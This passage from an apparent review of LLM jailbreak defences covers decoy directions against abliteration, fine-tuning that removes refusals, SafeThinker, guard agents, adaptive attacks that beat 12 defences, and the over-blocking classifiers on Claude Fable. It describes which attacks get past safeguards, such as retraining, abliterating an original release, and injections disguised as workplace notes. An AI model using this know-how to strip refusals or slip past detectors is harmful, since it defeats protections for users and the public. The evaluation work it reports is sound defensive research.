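DDO's tests did not include attackers who retrain the model, which is the largest gap in the protection of open weights. Retraining doesn't require finding the refusal direction, the step DDO disrupts. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2's refusals with a few training steps on harmful examples, and their recovery-trained model was vulnerable too. Even harmless training data can weaken refusal. None of the models in those tests had decoys, so the results don't show how much retraining a DDO model would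 resist. But the ability to answer is still in its weights, and there is no evident reason why decoys would stop retraining from removing the refusals.

DDO also assumes that attackers do not have the original model. If a developer has already published it, an attacker can ignore the hardened copy and abliterate the original. DDO is therefore most useful before a first release.

Many people can also use a model modified in a single successful attack. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behaviour on public sites, with tens of millions of downloads. That count is not limited to abliteration. Making an attack harder deters people who would have to carry it out themselves, but does little to stop those who download the result.

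### Reasoning about safety and adding safety context

Users of a closed service can't ablate a direction or retrain the weights, but the developer can read activations with linear probes, for instance, or change them with activation capping. Releasing the weights removes this advantage over attackers. The developer's own steering, even for harmless purposes, may also weaken refusal for every user.

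One defence against text-based attacks is to train a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI does this by training models on reasoning written with the policy in view. The model may then recognise a disguised purpose before it starts its answer. But recognising a risk doesn't ensure a refusal, as o1-preview's answers to past-tense requests showed. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 under an attack that disguises the request, and its final answer was rated more harmful than its reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge scored the harmfulness of the reasoning at 3.28 and the final answer at 4.19.

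Another approach leaves the estimate of risk to a separate component. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to the last layer of a frozen model. If a request looks clearly harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal. If it looks harmless, a copy of the model with Qi and colleagues' recovery training answers. In uncertain cases, the system compares the two models' next-token predictions. Where they differ sharply, the recovery-trained copy chooses the token, and elsewhere the system mixes the predictions:

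P = (1 − λ) · P_original + λ · P_copy

This defence requires control over the model's internals and its choice of tokens, so only whoever runs the model can use it. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of ten-token prefills from 81.5% to 3.3%. The recovery-trained copy did better alone, at 0.6%, probably because the full system still mixes in the original model's predictions in uncertain cases. Mixing the predictions for every request gave a rate of 5.8%. The full system was stronger against other attacks. In attacks using nested fictional scenes, for example, it gave no harmful answers, while the copy alone gave them 6.6% of the time. The defence only slightly lowered scores on tests of conversation, database queries and school mathematics.

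Someone who has only text access to a model can still protect an application built on it. Xu and colleagues put a guard between the user and the model. The guard blocks clearly unsafe requests. For every other request, it writes a short safety report and places it in the context before the request. The report uses the same effect as token contamination, but to make refusal more likely. They tested a quick guard that reads the request once and a slower agent that gathers evidence with several tools. The table shows the percentage of attacks using AdvBench requests that succeeded on Qwen3-Thinking.

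| Attack | No defence | Quick guard | Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent using GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 82 | 20 | 7 | 25 |
| Disguise and reconstruction | 98 | 67 | 1 | 15 |
| Automated attack on reasoning | 88 | 70 | 54 | 27 |
| Multi-turn story | 100 | 69 | 54 | 50 |

The agent stopped almost all attacks that used one kind of disguise, but multi-turn attacks still succeeded about half the time. Those successes may be less serious than they sound, because Xu and colleagues counted any answer that showed no sign of refusing or redirecting the request as a success. With the GPT-OSS agent, the average harmfulness score under the multi-turn attack was 1.04, close to the minimum of 1. Without a defence, the invented-citation attack succeeded 82% of the time but still had the minimum harmfulness score. The results also combine the effects of blocking and the added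 report, so they don't show how much the report contributes.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these defences were tested against attacks that already existed when they were designed, but real attackers can change their methods. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with over 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

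Fixed safety instructions did badly: one defence adds text to the prompt that has been optimised to block known jailbreaks, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 98% of the time. Separate detectors did little better against prompt injection. An automated search got past three of them over 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless texts.

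These rates are better evidence of whether a determined attacker can break a defence than of how hard that would be in practice. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave the search the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service need not reveal. A service can also limit attempts and close accounts. However, the human participants succeeded in every scenario they tried, even with limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

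Adaptive tests are more informative than tests on a fixed set of attacks because a defence can learn the features of that set, just as a model trained to refuse can learn the wording of standard requests. The low rates for *SafeThinker* and for the agents that write safety reports are therefore best read as results against familiar attacks.

### The newest Claude models and their classifiers

Safety classifiers can interrupt ordinary users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Even at that rate, most interruptions could be mistakes. If one session in 1,000 were a real attempt at misuse and the safeguards triggered in 40 of them, at least 39 of those 40 interruptions would affect innocent users. Fable's design makes these mistakes less disruptive,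 because a weaker Claude model answers instead of the user getting a refusal.

Anthropic has since tightened and loosened these safeguards. One jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on the models. When they returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new techniques. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier safeguards had blocked a lot of legitimate work.

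Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lets readers partly separate the model's behaviour from the effect of its safeguards. Mythos is again the same model with more permissive safeguards, and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That finding applies to the whole product, including its classifiers, and does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on the company's standard safety evaluations, which cover its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, so the model's own behaviour had not improved across the board. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still blocked some harmless uses and were more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

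The current version keeps the same arrangement. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards with allowing it to offer the model to everyone. The company evidently doesn't rely only on the model's own refusals in these fields.

None of these findings is an attack success rate, and they don't allow a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 models. To measure the model's own robustness directly, researchers would need to run the same adaptive text attacks with the classifiers on and then off. Steering tests would show how the model would behave if someone obtained its weights. The classifiers would then offer no protection, and the attacker could use every white-box method that already works on open models.
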